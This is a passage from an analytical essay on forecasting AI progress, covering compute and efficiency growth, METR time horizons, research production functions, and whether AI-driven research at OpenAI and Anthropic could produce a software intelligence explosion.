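The part in square brackets is all the compute used so far, counted in units of the first year's compute. κ is the scaling exponent, which Lu sets at 0.048. Because it is so small, reducing the loss from 1.0 to 0.68 takes about 3,000 times the starting compute. The waiting time depends almost entirely on γ:

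| Doublings per year (γ) | Yearly efficiency factor | Years to reach a loss of 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | about 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |

"Efficiency" here means useful computation per unit of time and power, so it reflects both better chips and better methods. It is not the same as the tock rate in the standard calculation.

Lu also compares a "hare" with a "turtle". The hare starts with 150,000 chips and doubles its efficiency twice a year, while the turtle starts with 10,000 chips and doubles its efficiency three times a year. Both reach the target in about five years. But the paper describes the turtle's rate as "tripling annually", although three doublings are an eightfold gain. If the turtle's efficiency only tripled each year, it would need more than nine years.

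The assumed rates look like this next to recent estimates:

| Forecast | Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, after 2025 | 1.9-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Davidson, after investors take notice | 3.7-fold, slowing to 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold | 5-fold, slowing to 2.5-fold |
| Aschenbrenner | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
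| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | 4- to 5-fold | No separate rate | – |
| Recent estimates | 5-fold | 3- to 10-fold | 15- to 50-fold |

### How the forecasts have fared

Cotra's biggest error was underestimating efficiency gains. Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 16 months, then assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can't directly optimise the training of a system nobody has built. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, points out that efficiency has improved faster at the frontier than on the easy target Hernandez and Brown used. It says Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close.

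Small differences in yearly efficiency growth compound quickly. From 2020 to 2026, efficiency rises about fivefold at 1.3-fold a year, but more than 700-fold at threefold a year. The difference is about 2 orders of magnitude, or more than five years of progress at Cotra's assumed rate. Cotra had said that efficiency was the least researched part of the model.

Forecasts also depend on how much compute full automation is assumed to need. Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox updated Davidson's model and moved its date for full automation from about 2040 to 2030. Faster growth rates alone moved it only to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. This rough estimate moved the date about as much as the growth data did.

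Davidson's scale is hard to test directly, because nobody has measured what share of cognitive work AI could readily do. Today's models are also hard to place on it. Epoch AI's trend puts the largest training runs at about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. If efficiency has risen threefold a year since 2020, a run of that size is equivalent to about 2 × 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms, roughly 45 times less than the 20% level requires. If efficiency has risen tenfold a year, the run is equivalent to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, about 30 times what that level requires.

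Aschenbrenner's near-term forecasts have been more accurate. Compute has grown more than 3.2-fold a year, and most recent estimates put efficiency growth above that rate too. He expected models to master GPQA, a science test, within a generation or two. The best model then scored about 60%, and by September 2025 the test was close to saturated, according to David Rein, who helped create it. Aschenbrenner also expected a modest amount of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason for longer, and OpenAI released its first reasoning models three months after his essay came out.

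*How did Leopold do?* (2026), a check from March that its author mostly delegated to Claude, also found investment and efficiency ahead of the forecast. It found that AI revenue was behind and that the predicted "drop-in" remote worker hadn't arrived. The date for the forecast about AI researchers is still a year away.

The forecast for mathematics in *AI in 2030* was only a lower bound, so it wasn't wrong, but it was too low. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected AI to help mathematicians formalise sketches of proofs by 2030. It gave proving a substantial new theorem without help as an example of a task on which scaling had so far brought little improvement, but AI systems were doing this by 2026.

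Lu's equation can reproduce the total fall in OpenAI's loss, but not how the loss changed over time. Fitting it to losses of 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 about four years later gives γ ≈ 2.1 and a steady fall of about 0.06 a year, whereas the recorded loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The equation also sets no minimum loss, so it would eventually predict a loss of almost zero.

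Early in 2025 Epoch AI used the standard calculation to predict that progress was about to speed up. Training compute had been nearly flat since GPT-4, and new models were about to use ten times as much. If efficiency doubled every five months, the high end of its estimates, a tenfold increase in compute was worth:

log2(10) × 5 months ≈ 17 months of efficiency gains

Adding the ten months left in 2025 gave 27 months' worth of progress by the end of the year, more than in the whole period since GPT-4.

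Progress sped up mainly because of reasoning models. GPT-4.5, the large model that was supposed to show the benefit of scale, gained far less on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than they did.

The specific forecasts were mixed in accuracy. Epoch AI's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, was 90% by the end of 2025, and the best published result was about 81%, from Claude Opus 4.5. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 75% and the best published result was about 40%, from GPT-5.2. Models have since scored well above 75%, so that forecast was too early by less than a year. Epoch AI also expected agents to improve but remain unimpressive, because they would still struggle to stay coherent over long tasks. METR's time horizon for the best agents rose from about one hour to almost five during 2025.

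### Where the multiplication goes wrong

A forecaster can easily count an efficiency gain twice when the gain depends on scale. By Gundlach and colleagues' curves, the transformer's saving over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. If a developer trains the same kind of transformer with ten times the compute, effective compute measured against LSTMs rises about 24-fold. The forecaster can use that figure if they also use LSTMs to estimate how much ability each tenfold increase in effective compute adds. But forecasters usually estimate this from transformers, such as the Llama models used for the ECI, and measured against those, effective compute rises only tenfold. The extra 2.4-fold is already included in the ability a transformer gains from ten times the compute.

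Rates measured on loss also may not apply to useful tasks. The threefold figure for efficiency comes largely from studies of pretraining loss. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the gain on the ECI was equivalent to about a thousandfold increase in training compute, whereas a forecast based on OpenAI's loss curve alone would have predicted almost no improvement.

Much of that gain came from post-training, which forecasts based only on pretraining compute and pretraining efficiency leave out. Aschenbrenner avoids this omission by counting unhobbling separately, but adding unhobbling to Epoch AI's tenfold efficiency figure would count many of the same improvements twice, because that figure already includes post-training.

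The multiplication also treats compute and efficiency as independent, when researchers need compute to find better methods. This makes no difference while both trends continue, but it matters a lot if one of them changes. Suppose that growth in compute halves on a logarithmic scale, from fivefold a year to 2.2-fold:

| Assumption about efficiency | Growth in effective compute per year | OOMs per year | Pace compared with before |
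|---|---|---|---|
| Still grows threefold | 6.7-fold | 0.83 | 70% |
| Slows in proportion to compute | 3.9-fold | 0.59 | 50% |

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that halving the growth rate of compute should halve the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can do. Both have grown at steady rates, and in the paper's model, better methods come from experiments, which need compute. The model assumes that AI won't be able to speed up research by itself without more compute, which other researchers dispute.

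### Extrapolating ability directly

Forecasters can extrapolate capability scores directly, without separating compute from efficiency or estimating any developer's undisclosed training compute. The best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so if the trend continues, it will be about 15 points higher in a year.

The line also provides a check on the standard calculation. If each OOM of compute is worth about 9 points, a gain of 15 points a year is 1.7 OOMs, or about 50-fold growth in effective compute. Physical compute accounts for fivefold growth, which leaves tenfold growth in efficiency, the same as Epoch AI's best guess. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI partly relied on the ECI for its guess, and the figure of 9 points comes from only 12 Llama models.

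METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, the time that a task takes a person. METR researchers give an AI agent tasks that take people from a few seconds to about ten hours, and record which ones it completes. They then fit a curve that can be written as:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, s is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the success rate is 50%. If h is two hours and s is 0.8, an agent should complete 84% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can do two-hour tasks reliably.

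In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, Rein, a METR researcher, describes some of the tasks:

- A task of a few seconds is to pick out which of several files probably contains a password. GPT-2 could do this.
- A task of several minutes is to write a short script that processes a table of data. Models could do this by about the time of GPT-4.
- A task of about eight hours is to repair a neural network whose internal representations of words somebody has scrambled.

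To get the human times, METR has people with relevant expertise attempt many of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. It estimates the times for the remaining tasks. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, also pointed out that multiplying two-digit numbers and solving a simple differential equation might each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, though far fewer people can do the second. Rein replied that METR wants to remove expertise from the measure, because models already have plenty of knowledge but lack the ability to carry out long series of actions.

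Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Rein's reasons are that METR worries most about the risks from these abilities, that developers concentrate on them, and that a program can check the answers. The time horizon may therefore overstate what models can do in other kinds of work.

METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was about two hours in September 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, compared with the roughly two and a half hours expected from the old trend. Growth had already sped up in 2024. A forecast made by fitting a line to the earlier ECI scores would also have been too low.

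Direct extrapolation works as long as the causes of past progress continue, and forecasters don't need to know what those causes are. For the same reason, it can't predict how much progress would slow if a chip shortage halved the growth of compute. Past scores are consistent with progress slowing to 70% of its old pace or to 50%, and choosing between the two requires a theory of how improvements in methods depend on compute.

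## What happens to progress if compute growth slows or AI takes over efficiency research?

If growth in training compute slowed from fivefold to twofold a year, effective compute would grow at about 43–66% of its previous pace on a logarithmic scale. If AI systems took over the search for better methods, progress could speed up, and this may already be happening at one developer. Both outcomes depend on how far researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

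### Researchers and experiments

A new optimizer or a better mix of text is only an idea until somebody has trained models with and without it. Efficiency research therefore takes both labour, L, and compute for experiments, K. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combined the two in a formula that economists often use:

research input = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

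Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and more researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing experiments better or running smaller ones. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers spend much of their time waiting for compute to test their ideas. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

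The table shows what happens to research input when labour grows and experiment compute doesn't, with equal weights on both:

| Labour | Complements (σ = 0.5) | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | Substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

In the complements column, research input can never more than double, however many researchers there are.

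Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. When the relative price of labour doubles, a developer that minimises its costs should multiply its compute per researcher by 2^σ. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

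But useful experiments may have to get bigger as the best models do. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that replaces raw compute with the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

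The result depends on which input you think matters, and statistical noise doesn't explain the conflict. Using the larger of the two published standard errors for each estimate, the 95% intervals are roughly 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7, which don't overlap.

The data on experiment compute are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI has since found that developers use most of their compute on experiments. A fixed ratio also makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction, so the second estimate depends on how headcounts moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

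### If compute growth slows

A slowdown to about twofold growth a year is quite plausible. On current trends, the largest training run will need every AI chip in the world sometime between 2030 and 2032. After that, it can grow only as fast as the stock of chips, which Epoch AI expected to grow 2.3-fold a year. Money could run short sooner, because the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year. The main reason to expect no slowdown before 2030 is that AI companies' revenue may keep growing fast enough to pay for the chips.

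How much a slowdown in compute growth would reduce progress depends on what happens to efficiency. The table starts with compute growing fivefold and efficiency growing threefold. It assumes that each doubling of research input brings a fixed number of doublings in efficiency, and that experiment compute grows as fast as training compute.

| Scenario | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Pace compared with before | Years to gain 4 OOMs |
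|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute still grows fivefold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 100% | 3.4 |
| Compute grows twofold, efficiency unaffected | 3-fold | 6-fold | 66% | 5.1 |
| Compute grows twofold, research depends equally on compute and labour | 1.9-fold | 3.9-fold | 50% | 6.8 |
| Compute grows twofold, research depends on compute alone | 1.6-fold | 3.2-fold | 43% | 7.9 |

The third scenario uses the Cobb-Douglas function and a research workforce that doubles every year. Research input then grows by a factor of √(5 × 2) ≈ 3.2 a year before the slowdown and √(2 × 2) = 2 a year after it. In Davidson's 2023 report, the gap between 20% and full automation is four orders of magnitude. The slowdown would add between 1.7 and 4.5 years to the wait for full automation.

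OpenAI's models kept improving in the two years after GPT-4 even though its training runs hardly grew, which seems to favour the milder scenario. But OpenAI's total spending on research compute was rising, so its researchers could run more experiments. A worldwide chip shortage would limit both experiments and training runs.

A legal limit on large training runs would work differently, because it would leave developers with spare chips. Something similar happened on a small scale in August 2026, when OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure systems because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber abilities. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that in the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to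 other models. A limit on the largest runs could therefore slow ticks while giving researchers more compute to look for tocks.

The most pessimistic published forecast comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, in which the length of tasks that AI can do grows in proportion to compute growth. Using OpenAI's projection of its future compute, the paper estimates that AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than it would if the trend simply continued.

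That delay is only as reliable as the assumption of proportional growth, which can't be tested with past trends because they were steady. The researchers add some experimental evidence, which they call limited.

Other forecasters expect a slowdown for a different reason. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* found that time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute and could no longer grow faster than the total. METR's latest results show no such slowdown. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still growing exponentially in November 2026.

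### The argument for a software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is runaway progress that comes from better methods alone, with AI doing the research while the number of chips stays fixed.

If a company's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers, a new method that halves the compute each one needs would let the same chips run 2,000. The larger workforce could then look for further improvements, which would allow still more AI researchers. Each improvement is usually harder to find than the last, so the outcome depends on whether the workforce grows fast enough to compensate.

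Forecasters describe this with a returns parameter, r:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

If r is 1, doubling research input doubles efficiency, which doubles the number of AI researchers, and progress continues at a constant rate. If r is above 1, each round more than replaces the effort that went into it. In the simplest version, where twice as many researchers do twice as much work and experiments aren't a constraint, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Here are the results if the first doubling takes six months:

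| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | about 510 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3.0 months | 2.1 months | 20 months |

Ten doublings make efficiency about 1,000 times as high. With r at 2, the formula gives infinite efficiency less than a month later, which is impossible. Any real explosion would slow down as methods approached whatever limits they have.

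### The objection from experiments

The feedback loop adds AI researchers without adding chips. If labour and compute have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research input by a factor of only √2. For progress to accelerate, r must then exceed 2 rather than 1.

If labour and compute are complements, research input soon reaches a limit. An explosion would then require improvements to get easier to find as methods improve, even with a fixed research effort. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have produced an explosion. If labour and compute are substitutes, r above 1 is enough. Their two estimates of σ, 2.58 and −0.10, therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether an explosion is plausible.

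Better methods reduce the compute needed to train an experimental model to a given level. But they also raise the level of the best models, so a company can still run only the same number of experiments near that level.

Tasks that AI can't do are another constraint. If AI does 90% of research work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research becomes only ten times as fast. Tadepalli therefore models efficiency gains, which let the same chips do more research, separately from capability gains, which shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute, so the model can't show whether a shortage of it would prevent an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds possible shortages of inference compute, training compute and data.

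### Scale-dependent gains and Davidson's reply

Estimates of r usually come from past growth. If efficiency tripled in a year while research input grew 2.5-fold, r would be:

ln 3 / ln 2.5 ≈ 1.2

But if some of that gain came from training larger models, r is too high for a world where compute stops growing. Davidson illustrates the problem with invented numbers for mixtures of experts. Suppose they improve efficiency 1.1-fold when first discovered, but 4-fold after training runs have grown a thousandfold. Anyone who measures the improvement at the end will credit the discovery with a 4-fold gain. During a software intelligence explosion, training runs couldn't grow nearly that much, so a similar discovery would give only the 1.1-fold gain.

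Davidson accepts the objection in principle but replies that the size of the effect depends on how often a company re-measures its efficiency. He guesses that this happens every few months. In that case, both the old and new methods use mixtures of experts by the second comparison, so most of the later growth in the compute this saves cancels out. Only growth in compute since the last measurement can inflate the result. Davidson concludes that the effect is small and probably would not slow an explosion significantly.

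The correction may matter more than that suggests. In Davidson's earlier example of a company that triples its compute in a year, retesting at the old scale cuts the measured gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. That lowers r by about a quarter, however fast research input grows. An r of 1.2 would become 0.9, below the threshold of 1. Measuring more often would shrink the correction, but it would still matter for a company whose r is close to 1.

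The reply also applies only to companies' private figures. Public estimates often span many years, so they include much more compute growth. By the Forethought calculation described earlier, about half of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025, on a logarithmic scale, depended on that growth, so an estimate of r from that period would have to be halved. Davidson asks AI companies to test their new methods at the old scale and publish the results, which would replace these guesses with a measurement.

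### How much research AI does now

AI agents now do a lot of work inside the leading developers. In January 2026 the typical OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June.

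OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The roughly monthly doubling that Emberson estimates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* can't last long, because $600 of use a day would grow to about $2.5 million a day within a year. Agent use is also an input to research rather than a measure of its results. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company's supply of compute had grown too. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures, and that compute may become a tighter constraint as other constraints ease.

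Agents still need help with long tasks. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote.

OpenAI published a follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems. If an improvement needs both kinds of work, the harder kind limits how quickly it can be made.

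### The evidence from Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining internal benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

METR measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

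Both numbers are less certain than they look. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for the 80% figure, so outsiders can't check the part of the finding that matters most here.

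The result still surprised well-informed people. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR also found no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too.

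If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps:

1. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
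2. Researchers also need experiments. In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in research input, so 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess is a tenfold speed-up of researchers, close to the 12-fold that Anthropic staff informally report.

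The first step depends on how fast efficiency was already growing, which is disputed. With compute growing fivefold a year, efficiency's logarithmic growth rate has to rise to 2.7 times its previous level if efficiency was growing tenfold a year, and to 3.5 times if it was only tripling. The second step depends on σ. If the inputs are substitutes, with σ = 2, labour has to increase only about 3- to 6-fold.

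If labour and compute were complements with σ = 0.5 and equal weights, extra labour alone could at most double research input. So if METR is right about both the speed-up and AI's share of it, labour and compute can't be very strong complements at present. They could become so later, because researchers may still be using up gains that need few experiments, such as fixing bugs sooner and dropping weak ideas earlier.

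Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This assumes that experiments won't limit progress more than they do now, and the strongest public evidence on whether they will is a redacted analysis of one company.

### Can AI choose the right experiments?

Good judgement about experiments would ease the shortage directly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this judgement separately from coding ability. In each of eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent writes the code and runs the experiments. The model has one H100 chip, 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours in total to get the best score it can.

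The benchmark then measures the model against human experts. In the production function, a model with better judgement has much the same effect as more compute for experiments.

These experiments are small, though. At 40% utilisation, 40 hours on an H100 is about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly what Google used to train BERT-Base in 2018. The test can't show whether a model would be equally good at choosing experiments for methods that help only in very large training runs. The tasks are also scored, so the model doesn't have to decide which problem is worth working on.

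Models did poorly on METR's tests of more open-ended judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended work to METR's tests. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that chose experiments well might therefore still be poor at choosing the goal.

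### Shorter forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has a model that combines most of these factors. It extrapolates time horizons to estimate when AI will be able to do all of a developer's coding. It then treats coding labour and experiment compute as joint inputs to experiments, and multiplies the result by "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments. In the model, efficiency research speeds up as AI improves at both coding and taste. One of the model's developers said that, with their central settings, the estimated speed-up was only about 1.1-fold around the time of the model's release.

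According to Mowshowitz, METR's report on Anthropic led many people to expect faster progress. He notes that a twofold speed-up by now is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automated research. If that trend continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

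These shorter forecasts rest largely on evidence from one company, so they share that evidence's weaknesses. If the true speed-up is 1.4-fold, or if hiring explains more of it than METR thinks, the case for 2027 is much weaker. The forecasts also depend on models' research taste improving, including on the open-ended questions where models did badly in METR's tests.

### Institutions and the pace of change

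Faster research wouldn't necessarily change the rest of the world at the same speed. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that people and organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit from AI, so the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly they do. A drug company whose AI designs a promising molecule in a day, for instance, still has to run clinical trials that take years.

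Newsroom America reports that Kapoor also told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised by models' weak results on open-ended tasks. Many decisions in institutions call for open-ended judgement, which gives institutions another reason to change slowly.

The three researchers' argument is weakest for AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. OpenAI's median researcher went from modest use of agents to using $600 worth a day in under eight months, much faster than a hospital or a court could reorganise its work. Efficiency research could therefore speed up long before most of the economy does, so slow adoption elsewhere would be weak evidence that this research hasn't sped up.
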